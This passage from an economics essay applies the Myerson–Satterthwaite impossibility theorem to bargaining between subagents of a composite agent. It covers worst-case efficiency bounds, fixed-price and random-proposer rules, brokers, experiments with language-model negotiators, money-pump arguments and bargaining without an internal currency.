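B's offer reaches A's price exactly when *b* exceeds *a* by at least 1/4, so this equilibrium attains the second best. But A and B may not reach this equilibrium. In *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), Leininger, Linhart and Radner describe one family of equilibria in which the bids vary smoothly with the values and another in which they change in steps. In a simple case of the second kind, A and B are each willing to trade only at a price of 0.5. They trade only if *a* is below 0.5 and *b* is above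 it, for an expected gain of 1/8. If A always asks 1 and B always offers 0, they never trade, but neither can do better by changing its bid alone.

Leininger, Linhart and Radner found this discouraging for practical use of the midpoint rule, unless bargainers happen to stick to the straight-line bids. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Palfrey and Srivastava later showed how to modify the rule so that every equilibrium attains the second best. Without such a modification, the second best is the most that subagents can achieve by bargaining, and they may well fall short of it.

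### Values with gaps between them

The theorem is false without the assumption of positive density. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's own counterexample, the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, each with probability one half. Trade produces a gain only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3. If they trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing, every beneficial trade happens, nobody loses and nobody has a reason to lie.

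The proof fails here because lying is no longer useful. A seller with value 1 could claim a value of 4, but a seller with value 4 never sells, so the lie would gain it nothing. In the hour example, by contrast, an A with value 0.4 can always claim a slightly higher value and still sell most of the time. Rents build up through these small lies, which a gap in the possible values rules out.

Myerson and Satterthwaite add that even a small positive density across the whole of both intervals brings the impossibility back. By their formula, the smallest subsidy jumps from zero to about 1/2, which is the whole expected gain from trade. Yet a fixed price of 2 would still achieve nearly every good trade, since values in the gaps would rarely occur. The subsidy needed for full efficiency can therefore be large even when the loss from settling for slightly less is tiny.

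Efficient trade can be impossible even when each side has only a few possible values. In Myerson's example, the hour is worth 0 or 80 to A and 100 or 20 to B. An A that values the hour at 0 can claim 80 and still sell to a B that values it at 100, so it has a reason to lie. Myerson points out that the problem disappears if B owns the hour to begin with. The only good trade is then from a B at 20 to an A at 80, and a fixed price of 50 makes it happen. Manea and Maskin (2022), in *Withholding and Damage in Bayesian Trade Mechanisms*, give another example in which efficient trade is impossible. The seller's value is 3 or some number *s* between 0 and 1, and the buyer's is 1 or 4. Under the best mechanism, a seller at *s* and a buyer at 1 trade with probability 2/(2 + *s*), so if *s* is 1/2, they miss one good trade in five.

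Othman and Sandholm's *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?* (2009) measured how often efficient trade is possible when each party has finitely many possible values. They gave each party the same number of values, interleaved so that the two never tied, and had a computer search for payments that would satisfy all the conditions. When they rounded a uniform distribution to these values, efficient trade was possible with fewer than five values each and impossible with five or more. With random probabilities, it was possible in 97% of cases with three values each but in only 0.1% with ten. With bell-shaped distributions centred at random, the share fell more slowly, from 99% to 32%.

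Many of these exceptions are less encouraging than they sound because, as Othman and Sandholm note, efficient trade was often possible because there was little to trade, with the seller likely to have a high value and the buyer a low one. Efficient trade was hardest to achieve when a good trade was almost certain. In the rounded uniform case, the average subsidy rose from 0.017 with five values each to 0.119 with twenty, approaching the 1/6 of the continuous case.

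These results matter for subagents because a part of an agent may not value things on a fine scale. If A and B can each tell only whether the hour matters a little or a lot, they may be able to trade efficiently at a fixed price. A subagent whose valuation depends on many shifting considerations is closer to the continuous case.

### The premises inside an agent

The proof uses each of its other premises at an identifiable point, and a composite agent might lack any of them:

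| Premise | Its part in the proof | How an agent might differ |
|---|---|---|
| No outsider pays in | A's and B's gains must come from their own trade | A third subagent might subsidise the trade, or profit from arranging it |
| Quasi-linear utility | Gains add up, and money can pay the rents | The agent may have no internal currency |
| A owns the hour, and both may refuse once they know their values | The worst-placed types cannot expect a loss | Subagents might commit themselves earlier, or share control |
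| Two parties | A and B have nobody else to trade with | Many subagents might compete for the hour |
| Independent values | A's own value tells it nothing about B's | The same events may shape both values |
| A common prior | Both parties use the same F₁ and F₂ | Subagents may disagree about the probabilities |
| A single deal | This trade alone must cover the rents | The same subagents may bargain every day |
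| Values that nobody can check | A can imitate any other type | Subagents might inspect one another |
| Parties that pursue their own gain | Honesty has to pay | Training may shape all the parts towards one goal |

The proof also assumes equilibrium, in which each party correctly predicts how the other will behave. Subagents might not, but relaxing the assumption does not necessarily make efficient trade possible. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) extends the impossibility to a class of other accounts of how parties choose, because under each of them a mechanism can reliably produce an outcome only if honest reporting of types would also be incentive compatible in the ordinary sense. The impossibility then applies to A and B even if they misjudge each other's bids.

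## How much of the gain is lost, in theory and in practice

In the hour example, hidden values cost A and B only about 16% of the possible gain. A gap of *g* between *b* and *a* has density 1 − *g*, so trading at every gap of at least 1/4 secures

∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g*, taken from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64.

Starting the integral at 0 gives the first best of 1/6.

Other distributions can make the loss larger. Suppose the hour is worth between 0 and a large number *T* to each subagent. The chance that B's value exceeds *t* is e^(−*t*), and the chance that A's value is below *t* is e^(*t* − *T*). B's value is then usually near 0 and A's near *T*, so B rarely values the hour more than A does. When B does, the two values are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, and the gap between them averages only 1. Each trade requires rents of 1 for A's types and 1 for B's, so the gap must average at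 least 2 across the trades that happen. The best A and B can do is trade whenever the gap is at least 1. As *T* grows, their share of the first best approaches 2/e, or about 74%. Blumrosen and Mizrahi found a case with this share in 2016, and nobody found a lower one until 2026.

### The worst case

Liu and colleagues proved that when values are independent, the second best is at least half the first best. This bound is exact, because they also found cases in which the second best comes arbitrarily close to half. Earlier work had shown only that the lowest possible share was between 0.317 and 0.736.

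In their proof, Liu and colleagues count each unit of money a mechanism has left over as α units of gain, and each unit it is short as a loss of α. By a standard duality result, it is enough to find, for every α, a trading rule that scores at least half the first best on this measure. They build the rule by going through B's possible values from the lowest up. At each one, they let the lowest-valued As trade just often enough to meet the target for that value. Every trade by a low-valued B raises the rents of all higher-valued Bs, so the later targets are harder to meet. To show that the procedure never gets stuck, they suppose that it does, take the shortest such case, and derive a shorter one from it, which is a contradiction.

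Bergemann, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets*, give a much shorter proof. They put a price τ on money and a weight on each party's temptation to misreport, and use these to replace the true values *a* and *b* with adjusted values *ã* and *b̃* that allow for rents. The second best is the smallest value that (1 + τ) × E[max(*b̃* − *ã*, 0)] can take over all valid prices and weights. They show in three steps that the first best is never more than twice this expression:

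1. Start at B's true value, move at random among B's possible values, and stop after a random time θ_B, which is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The adjusted value at the stopping point equals B's true value on average, and the same works for A. Since max(*b* − *a*, 0) is a convex function, the first best is at most the expected adjusted gain at the two stopping points.
2. The random movement makes some values more likely than they were under the prior, but by a factor of at most e^(κθ), where κ = τ/(1 + τ). The expected adjusted gain therefore grows by a factor of at most E[e^(κ(θ_A + θ_B))].
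3. With independent stopping times, this factor would be (1 + τ)², which is too large. But the first two steps allow any pairing of the times. If a long time for one party always goes with a short time for the other, the factor is less than 2(1 + τ), which gives the bound.

The same argument applies to parties that bargain over several things at once, as subagents probably would, provided that each party's value for a set of things is the sum of its values for the individual things.

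In the cases that approach the bound, A's value is nearly always close to 1 and B's close to 0, with a small chance that A's is exactly 0 and an equally small chance that B's is exactly 1. Liu and colleagues choose the distributions to make rents so large that, once the mechanism allows for them, an A with any value above 0 counts as if its value were above 1, and a B with any value below 1 counts as if its value were below 0. Only a trade between an A at exactly 0 and a B at exactly 1 leaves any money over. The best mechanism uses that money to support trades in which one party is at its extreme value, and excludes every trade between two intermediate values. By their formula, setting the parameter that controls the shape of the distributions to 1, 3 and 9 gives shares of about 64%, 54% and 51% as good trades become rarer.

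Less of the gain is lost under most distributions. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, find the exact worst case under more favorable conditions. One condition is that B's distribution has a monotone hazard rate: given that B's value is at least *t*, the chance that it is only just above *t* never falls as *t* rises. Under this condition, which the uniform distribution meets, the second best is at least 72.5% of the first best for any distribution of A's value, as long as both distributions are bounded. If A and B each have only two possible values, they can always secure at least 8/9 of the first best.

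A small outside subsidy also helps a great deal in the worst case. Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, calculate that a subsidy of 1% of the first best raises the guaranteed share from 50% to at least 56.6%, and a subsidy of 10% raises it to about 73.5%. In the example of the hour, less of the gain is lost to begin with, so a 10% subsidy recovers less. It lowers the required gap from 0.25 to 0.21 and raises the share from 84% to 89%.

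These guarantees hold whatever an agent's parts want, as long as their values are independent. But they assume that the parts use the best mechanism for the distributions of those values, and someone has to work out what that mechanism is.

### What simple rules secure

The simplest rule is a fixed price that either party may refuse. In the hour example, a price of 1/2 yields an expected gain of 1/8, which is 75% of the first-best gain.

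In *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, McAfee (2007) proves a lower bound for other distributions. At a price of *p*, A is willing to sell with probability F₁(*p*) and B is willing to buy with probability 1 − F₂(*p*). The share of the first-best gains achieved is at least the smaller of these two probabilities. If B's median value is above A's, any price between the two medians therefore achieves at least half of the first-best gains.

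The proof splits the gain at the price *p* into B's part, above *p*, and A's part, below it. B's part is F₁(*p*) times the integral of 1 − F₂(*t*) over all *t* above *p*. The first-best gain above *p* is the integral of F₁(*t*)(1 − F₂(*t*)) over the same range. Since F₁(*t*) is at most 1, B's part is at least F₁(*p*) times that first-best gain. The same reasoning applies to A's part.

McAfee also observes that the share of the gain lost to private information tends to be largest when there is little to gain. Suppose both values are exponentially distributed and B's average is 1. As A's average rises from 1/2 to 1 to 2, the first-best gain falls from 2/3 to 1/2 to 1/3, and the share of it achieved by the best fixed price falls from about 81% to 74% to 68%. The cases near the one-half bound fit the same pattern. A composite agent could thus lose a large fraction of the gains from some internal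 bargain but lose little overall, if A is nearly always the right owner.

When B's median is below A's, a fixed price may secure almost none of the gain. In the example with values between 0 and *T*, good trades can occur anywhere in the range, but the gap between the two values is usually small, so any single price misses nearly all of these trades and secures less than 2/*T* of the first best.

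Letting one party name the price solves this problem, because the price then moves with that party's value. Under the random-proposer rule, a coin toss decides whether A or B makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the example with the long range, A asks for 1 more than its value and B offers 1 less than its own. Either way, they trade when B's value exceeds A's by at least 1, just as under the best mechanism. In the hour example, the rule yields an average gain of 1/8, the same as a fixed price of 1/2.

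Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade*, were the first to prove that choosing between the two proposers secures a fixed share of the first best for all independent distributions, at least 1/8.23, or about 12%. Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, raised the guarantee for the coin toss to 1/e, or about 37%. The guarantee cannot exceed 43.7%, because Shang and Chen (2026), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, constructed cases in which the coin toss does no better than that.

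| Rule | The hour | Values from 0 to a large *T* | Lowest share in any case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mechanism | 84% | 74% | 50% |
| Random proposer | 75% | 74% | Between 37% and 44% |
| Best fixed price | 75% | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The random-proposer rule seems easy to build into an agent. It needs no mediator and no designer who knows the distributions of the subagents' values, although each subagent must have a good idea of the other's distribution. It also needs a way to pick the proposer at random that neither subagent can influence.

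### Bargainers who misjudge each other

The 84% that A and B can reach with the midpoint rule depends on each correctly predicting the other's bids. People facing an unfamiliar game often don't reason that way. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaces equilibrium with a model that better fits experiments on such games. A level-1 bargainer assumes the other side bids at random, whatever its value, and chooses its best reply. A level-2 bargainer assumes it faces a level-1 bargainer, and so on. Most people in the experiments reason at levels 1 to 3.

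Crawford finds that under the midpoint rule, two level-1 bargainers gain much less than they would in equilibrium, and two level-2 bargainers gain much more. In the hour example, a level-1 A thinks that B may offer anything up to 1, so it asks for 2*a*/3 + 1/3, while a level-1 B offers only 2*b*/3. They trade only when the gap is at least 1/2 and get half of the first-best gain. A level-2 A expects a level-1 B's low offers and asks for 2*a*/3 + 2/9, and a level-2 B offers 2*b*/3 + 1/9. They trade at nearly every gap above 1/6 and get about 92% of the first-best gain.

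Level-2 bargainers can beat the second best because each overestimates how aggressively the other bids, and so exaggerates less than would be best for itself. If they learned from experience, they would lose this advantage.

The choice of rules also matters more than it does in equilibrium. Crawford shows that, with uniform values, level-1 bargainers do better under the equivalent mechanism that asks for honest reports than under the midpoint rule. They assume that the reports they face are uniform, which is true when reports are honest, so they would secure the usual 84% of the possible gain. Level-2 bargainers do better under the midpoint rule. Someone designing an agent's internal bargaining would therefore want to know both what its parts value and how well they predict one another.

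### Evidence from people and language models

People who can talk often reach agreement despite hidden values. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes laboratory experiments in which Davis and Hyndman found high agreement rates and little delay, which they attribute to experience, social norms and communication. Camerer and colleagues found that the text of free-form negotiations contains signals that predict the outcome, which suggests that talk reveals some of what the parties would like to hide. People come to the laboratory after a lifetime of dealing with others who may remember how they behaved, so these results are encouraging for subagents only if subagents share such norms or reveal information in the same way.

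Field data cover far more bargains than experiments do, but they do not show what the item was worth to either side. Backus and colleagues studied over 25 million eBay negotiations, in which buyers and sellers exchange offers in turn, and found that patient buyers get lower prices and experienced traders capture more of the gain. When a negotiation fails, though, researchers cannot tell from the offers alone whether the parties missed a good trade or had none to make. They have to estimate each side's value before they can measure the loss, whereas in an experiment they can assign the values.

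In experiments with language models, researchers also assign the values, and they can repeat the bargain thousands of times. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five models released in 2025. Each model had a private limit, the least it could accept as seller or the most it could pay as buyer, and the two sides exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds. In two thirds of the negotiations, a trade could benefit both sides. In these, the average agreement rate ranged from 86% to 98%, depending on the model and its role.

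These rates are far higher than the 56% of good trades that A and B can make in the hour example, but the task was easier. About 60% of the items in the experimenters' catalogue came from Craigslist. For these, they drew the seller's limit uniformly between 0.6 and 0.9 times a low reference price, and the buyer's between 0.4 and 2.1 times that price. Hidden values could do little damage in such a market, because the best unsubsidised mechanism would make about 89% of the good trades and secure about 99% of the gain, by the same calculation as in the hour example.

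Even so, most of the models closed more than 89% of the good deals, which suggests that they held out for less than equilibrium bargainers would. Some also accepted deals that lost them money, which the theorem assumes parties refuse. When no good trade was possible, GPT-4.1 as seller sold at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, another OpenAI model. The instructions also included advice on strategy, such as opening aggressively and conceding gradually, so the results don't show how the models would bargain without it.

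When Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate examples of negotiation, the models' share of the gain roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but reduced that share somewhat. How much of the gain subagents lose may therefore depend on what their training rewarded.

Parties that nearly always agree can also lose part of the gain by taking a long time to do so. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. The models agreed 98.9% of the time, on contracts worth 95.4% of the first best. But they took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and at the experiment's discount rates the delay removed a further 21% to 34% of the first best.

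Only the buyer had private information in this experiment, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem did not require any loss. When both sides have hidden values, the loss can come from delay instead of missed trades. McAfee cites a 1993 result by Ausubel and Deneckere that bargainers with enough time can eventually make every beneficial trade, but gain no more in total than the original theorem allows, because delay reduces what each trade is worth. An observer who saw only who got the hour might conclude that A and B had bargained efficiently, even if they had spent much of it haggling.

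## Whether an outsider can profit from inefficient bargaining inside an agent

Under the best unsubsidised rules, A and B still lose 0.026 of the 0.167 they could gain from the hour. Coherence arguments suggest that an outsider could exploit an agent that wastes gains like this. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley notes that some writers frame these arguments in terms of dominated strategies and others in terms of exploitation or money-pumping. The difference matters for subagents with hidden values, because an agent can waste gains every day without anyone being able to take money from it.

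### Being pumped, missing gains and falling behind

An outsider pumps an agent by leading it through a series of trades to a sure loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson adds that the victim knows beforehand which decisions it will face, and still pays for something it could have kept for free. Suppose an agent with subagents A and B sells its next hour for 0.4 and then buys it back for 0.7. If A made both trades, A has the same hour and 0.3 less money, so the outsider has pumped it. But if A sold an hour it valued at 0.2, and B bought it back and valued it at 0.9, each gained 0.2. An observer who ignored the subagents could not tell the two cases apart.

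Hidden values do not expose A and B to a money pump as long as each can refuse any change it expects to lose from. Neither then expects a loss, so their combined expected gain is at least zero, which rules out a sure loss.

Private information about facts can seem to create a money pump. In Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), *The puzzle of the hats*, three players share the same prior and trust one another's rationality. They sit in the dark, each wearing a hat whose colour depends on a coin toss. The chance that the hats are of mixed colours is 3/4, so any player would pay $3 for a bet that returns $4 if they are. When the light goes on, at least one player always sees two hats of the same colour and lowers their estimate of that chance to 1/2. In *A Dutch book for group decision-making?*, a bookie sells the bet for $3 in the dark, buys it back for $2 in the light, and seems certain to make $1.

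The scheme fails because a rational player would not offer to sell at $2. Only one player sees two matching hats if the colours are mixed, but all three do if all the hats match. If the bookie picks one volunteer at random, a player who sees two matching hats and expects the others to volunteer on the same evidence is three times as likely to be picked if the colours are mixed as if they all match. Given that the bookie picks this player, the chance of mixed colours is therefore 3/4 again, and the bet is still worth $3.

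An agent can also miss a gain without losing anything it already has. When A and B have values of 0.4 and 0.6 and fail to trade, they miss a gain of 0.2, but no outsider receives it.

Missed gains can still make an agent fall behind a rival. Suppose that each day an agent's capital grows by 1% times the value of the hour to whichever subagent gets it. This value averages 0.667 if the hour always goes to the subagent that values it most, and 0.641 under the second best. After a year, a rival that always allocates the hour efficiently has about 10% more capital, even if the two agents never trade with each other. A rival whose subagents had the same kind of private information would have no such advantage.

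### The price of arranging the missing contract

Wentworth and Lorell argue that when subagents with vetoes leave a gain unclaimed, a third party could in principle arrange the missing contract and take a share of the gain. They expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to laypeople, and marketing them. They ask why economists who deny that a market behaves like a single agent aren't rich yet.

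The hour example seems to offer such an opportunity. Under the best unsubsidised rule, the hour stays with whichever subagent currently owns it whenever the two values are within 1/4 of each other. The two subagents therefore resemble Wentworth's committee, which keeps whatever pizza it already has.

But an outsider would have to pay a subsidy of 1/6 to recover gains worth only 0.026. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the outsider cannot reduce this cost by making the subsidy depend on the subagents' reports.

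The outsider might try to recover the subsidy by charging each subagent an entry fee of 1/12. An A with value *a* expects to gain (1 − *a*)²/2 under the efficient rule. Any A with a value above about 0.59 would therefore refuse to pay, as would any B with a value below about 0.41. The fee would work if the outsider collected it before the subagents learned their values, because each would then expect to gain 1/6. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, Crawford (1985) studies how the timing of such commitments affects what contracts can achieve.

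Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a profit-seeking broker. The broker can add or remove money but cannot own the hour, and A and B can trade only through it. A trade at a gap of *g* creates a gain of *g* and requires rents of 1 − *g*, which leaves 2*g* − 1 for the broker. The broker therefore allows only trades with a gap of at least 1/2. It pays A *b* − 1/2 and charges B *a* + 1/2, so neither subagent can improve its price by misreporting. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.9, A receives 0.4, B pays 0.7 and the broker keeps 0.3.

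Since a gap of *g* has density 1 − *g*, the total gain and the broker's profit, with both integrals taken from 1/2 to 1, are

∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/12 and ∫ (2*g* − 1)(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/24.

The same calculation for other minimum gaps shows what an outsider's profit costs A and B:

| Smallest gap at which they trade | Total gain | Outsider's profit | Left for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | −0.167 | 0.333 |
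| 1/4 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.141 |
| 3/8 | 0.114 | 0.033 | 0.081 |
| 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

A and B can reach the second row by themselves. An outsider that knows only the prior can profit only by preventing some of the trades in that row, which adds to the waste. A and B would never hire such a broker if they could bargain directly and reach the second best. But a part of an agent that carried all the messages between the others could impose itself as a broker.

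*Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) proves that when both values are uniformly distributed, over any ranges, trade through a profit-maximising broker secures at least half of the first-best gains from trade. The example of the hour is the worst case for uniform distributions. With other distributions, the share can be arbitrarily close to zero, even if everyone knows one party's value.

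For example, suppose everyone knows that something is worth 1 to A. Its value to B is at least *t* with probability 1/*t*, for every *t* from 1 to a maximum of 1,000. Without a broker, they can always trade at a price of 1 and gain 6.9 on average. A broker that pays A 1 and charges B *p* earns (*p* − 1)/*p* on average, which rises with *p*, so it charges 1,000. Trade then happens only once in a thousand times, so the broker reduces the average gain from 6.9 to about 1.

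### A better outcome that nobody can reach

A and B had to choose a rule before either knew the other's value. At that point, the midpoint rule with its straight-line bids is *incentive efficient*, meaning that no rule they are both willing to join gives them a larger expected total gain. It still leaves the hour with A when *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6, which looks like a mistake to an observer who knows both values.

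The subagents might still vote unanimously to change the rule once they know their own values, unless it is durable in Holmstrom and Myerson's sense. But the vote may reveal information. In the example where each subagent is either eager or reluctant to trade, suppose they use the low-trade plan. An eager subagent would vote for the high-trade plan, but a reluctant one would not. If both vote to switch, each learns that the other is eager, and the new plan no longer works because each then does better by pretending to be reluctant.

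A and B might also reopen a deal after it fails. If they can see each other's bids of 0.52 and 0.48, they can work out that their values are 0.4 and 0.6 and agree to trade at 0.5. But if they expected to do this, they would bid differently. Under the ordinary midpoint rule, if A's value is 0.4 and it bids as if its value were 0.5, its expected gain falls from 0.061 to 0.056. If they instead reopen every failed deal and trade at the midpoint of the values their bids imply, and B keeps to its usual bids, the same exaggeration raises A's expected gain from 0.077 to 0.097.

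Neeman and Pavlov (2010), in *Renegotiation-proof Mechanism Design*, ask which rules survive when the parties can always renegotiate afterwards. When each party knows its own value, a rule that survives must produce efficient outcomes, because the parties would renegotiate any others. In the paper's example of trade between two parties with independent values, no rule both survives renegotiation and leaves each party willing to take part. The second best therefore depends on A and B being able to walk away from a trade even after they discover it would benefit both.

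Myerson suggests one reason why parties might not renegotiate after a mediator has recommended terms. If one party makes a new offer, the other may take it as a sign of eagerness and wait for a better one. The first party would then soon concede its whole gain, so neither wants to make the first new offer.

These results limit what a coherence argument can count as waste. Showing that an agent follows a dominated strategy requires identifying a better strategy that was available to it. "Give B the hour whenever *b* exceeds *a*" is available to a single mind that knows both values, but not to A and B, who each know only their own value. Calling the pair irrational for missing the trade at 0.4 and 0.6 would hold it to a standard that no pair with the same private information could meet.

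The objection is weaker when applied to someone who can redesign the agent. A designer who can remove the secrecy has more options than A and B do, and may see the missed trades as a reason to remove it. A faster-growing rival will also pull ahead of the agent whether or not A and B could have done better.

### Outsiders who know more, or who take sides

An outsider can profit from the missed trades if it knows the subagents' values better than they know each other's. If A values the hour at 0.4, B values it at 0.6, and they fail to trade, the outsider could buy the hour from A for 0.41, sell it to B for 0.59, and keep 0.18. If it did this after every failed bargain and left the subagents almost nothing, it would collect nearly all of the missing 0.026, and they would have no reason to change their bids. If it shared more of the profit, they would have more reason to exaggerate and wait for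 its offer.

An outsider that also controls the only channel of trade can take more. With take-it-or-leave-it offers, its profit depends on what it knows:

| What the outsider knows | Its profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| One past value from each subagent | 1/60 | 1/20 |
| The prior | 1/24 | 1/12 |
| The prior and A's value | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| Both values | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The top row applies a rule from *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Peng and Shin, 2026). The outsider offers A the lower of the two past values and asks B for the higher one. An outsider that deals repeatedly with the same kinds of subagents can also learn more about them. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025) studies learning algorithms for a broker trying to approach the profit of the best mechanism in hindsight. In the hour example, a better-informed outsider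 takes a larger share of the gain but also wastes less of it.

Outsiders can also profit by helping one subagent against the other. Suppose A and B use the midpoint rule, and an outsider secretly reads A's bid and sells it to B. B can then match A's price whenever it is below *b*, which raises B's expected gain from 0.070 to 0.104. B would therefore pay up to 0.034 for the leak, while A's expected gain falls from 0.070 to 0.055. The pair gains overall, because B no longer misses trades by bidding too low. But if A finds out, it can raise its bid, which now acts as a take-it-or-leave-it price. B's expected gain then falls to 0.042, less than before the leak.

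A side deal can even become a money pump if one subagent can act without the other's consent. Suppose B is using the hour and A can let an outsider interrupt it, in which case B would lose 0.2. The outsider pays A 0.05 for permission, then charges B 0.15 to stay away. B keeps its hour, but the pair has lost 0.1. If A and B knew each other's values, B could pay A a little more than 0.05 to refuse, and the money would stay inside the agent. When their values are hidden, A may hold out for more than B will pay, or B may offer too little. Giving B a veto would prevent this loss, but vetoes also allow good trades to fail.

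## Bargaining when there is no money inside the agent

Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof assumes that A and B share a currency they value equally, which can be used to pay them the rents they need to report honestly. Firms have money, but a mind or a computer program may have nothing like it.

### What could serve as a currency

Influence over later choices is an obvious substitute for money. For example, B could take the hour today and A could get more say tomorrow. But a unit of influence is not worth the same to every subagent. If the majority decides, a subagent with 49% of the votes would give up a great deal for another 2%, while one with 20% might give up nothing. Computation is another possible substitute, but it is worth little to a subagent that already has as much as it can use. Later hours are easy to hand over, but A's value for tomorrow's hour is as private as its value for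 today's, so A could lie about the value of both the hour it gives up and the hour it receives.

If nothing serves as a currency, A can only lose by giving up the hour, so A always keeps it. Taking away A's right to refuse would not help, because each subagent wants the hour however little it values it, and will make whichever report gives it the best chance. Subagents report honestly only if their chances of getting the hour don't depend on their own reports. The hour is then worth 0.5 on average to whoever gets it, compared with 0.641 under the best rule with payments and 0.667 under the first best.

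The standard of efficiency also changes without a currency. If A values the hour at 0.4 and B values it at 0.6, leaving it with A is not a dominated outcome, because A would oppose giving it up for nothing. There may not even be a common unit in which B's 0.6 is more than A's 0.4. An agent with no internal currency can therefore use its hours poorly for years without ever choosing an outcome that all its subagents would reject.

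Barter recovers some of the gain. Suppose A controls today's hour and B controls tomorrow's, and they swap if both say they want to. Neither has a reason to lie, and they never miss a swap that both want. But they can miss more complex deals that would benefit both. Suppose A values today's hour at 0.6 and tomorrow's at 0.4, while B values them at 0.8 and 0.2. A refuses a straight swap. If A instead got tomorrow's hour for certain and gave up today's only if a coin landed heads, A would expect to gain 0.1 and B 0.2. The odds now work like a price, so A again has a reason to exaggerate how much it wants today's hour, since that could get it better odds.

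### When the hour makes the currency more valuable

Subagents may also have a currency whose worth depends on who holds it and what else they have. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient bargaining can then be possible. Their main condition is that the thing for sale is a *normal good*, meaning that parties would pay more for it if they were richer. Quasi-linear utility rules this out because it makes a party's value for the thing independent of how much money the party has.

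In Garratt and Pycia's simplest example, a party with *m* units of money has utility *m* without the good and (1 + *θ*)*m* with it, where *θ* is its private type, between 0 and 1. Computation might behave like this inside an agent, because a subagent can do more with its computation if it also has the hour in which to use it. Suppose A holds the hour and one unit of computation, and B holds three units. Garratt and Pycia's rule gives the hour and all four units to A with probability 1/4 and to B with probability 3/4.

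An A of type *a* expects ¼ · 4(1 + *a*) = 1 + *a*, which is what it already has. A B of type *b* expects 3(1 + *b*) instead of 3. Both are willing to take part, and neither can gain by lying, because the rule doesn't use any information from them. These are also the only fixed odds that every type would accept, since A would refuse a lower chance of winning and a B of type 0 would refuse to give A a higher one.

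No other outcome is better for both. If A and B each held some computation after the draw, the one without the hour would hold units worth more to the other. Both could do better by agreeing beforehand that the winner takes all the computation, with the odds adjusted to compensate whoever gave up more. Even when *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, so that B usually wins an hour that A could use better, any change that helped A would hurt B. Efficiency here requires only that the outcome not be dominated, so the hour no longer has to go to the subagent with the higher type.

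The loser of the draw gets nothing, so the rule works only if subagents cannot back out. It also depends on an unusually convenient utility function. For other utility functions, Garratt and Pycia assume that utility is strictly concave in money, so that each extra unit adds less, and that a party's type affects its value for the good proportionally more than its value for money. They then prove that efficient trade is possible for every initial division of the money but one, provided that neither party's utility varies too much with its type. If the seller is rich enough, it is efficient for the seller to keep the good, and if the seller is poor enough, it is efficient to sell it at a fixed price. Between these cases, they use a lottery whose odds depend on the parties' reports. Efficiency determines how much money each party must hold after each result of the draw, so only the odds can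 be adjusted to give the parties a reason to report honestly.

In one worked example, each party's utility is the logarithm of its money, plus its type if it gets the hour, with types between 2 and 100. If A reports a type of 40 and B reports 60, A gets 60% of the money and B gets 40%, whoever gets the hour. A party that reports a higher type has a better chance of getting the hour but receives less money. In this example, though, A starts with the hour and only about one part in 10²² of the money.

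The theorem allows less private information as utility gets closer to quasi-linear, so it is of little help to subagents with a currency that works almost like money. *Efficient bilateral trade* (2023) reports that under realistic assumptions about risk aversion, two parties can trade efficiently despite substantial private information, though people's attitudes to wealth may be a poor guide to how subagents value computation or influence. The result can also apply to decisions. In an earlier draft, Garratt and Pycia (2014) suggest that two parties who favour different sides of a yes-or-no decision could decide efficiently if each has more use for money when its own side wins.

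### Two things at once

Subagents rarely bargain over one hour in isolation. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, keep money and risk-neutral parties but let two parties negotiate over two assets. Applied to today's hour and tomorrow's, each subagent has three private values: one for each hour alone and one for the pair. The hours are complements if the pair is worth more than the two separate values added together, and substitutes if it is worth less. Whether efficient trade is possible depends on who owns what:

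| | One subagent owns both hours | Each owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Impossible | Possible |
| Substitutes | Possible | Impossible |

"Possible" means that some distributions of values allow it, and "impossible" that none do.

The top right case is the most useful. Suppose either hour alone is worth at most 1 to anyone, but a subagent with both can finish a task worth between 2 and 3. Both hours go to whichever subagent reports the higher value for the pair. The winner pays 1 less than the loser's report, and the loser receives 1. Both do best by reporting honestly, as in Vickrey's rules, and the loser gets at least what its own hour was worth. The winner always pays at least 1, so nobody has to subsidise the trade. Hidden values don't prevent an efficient trade here because the hours are worth so much more together that the gain covers every rent.

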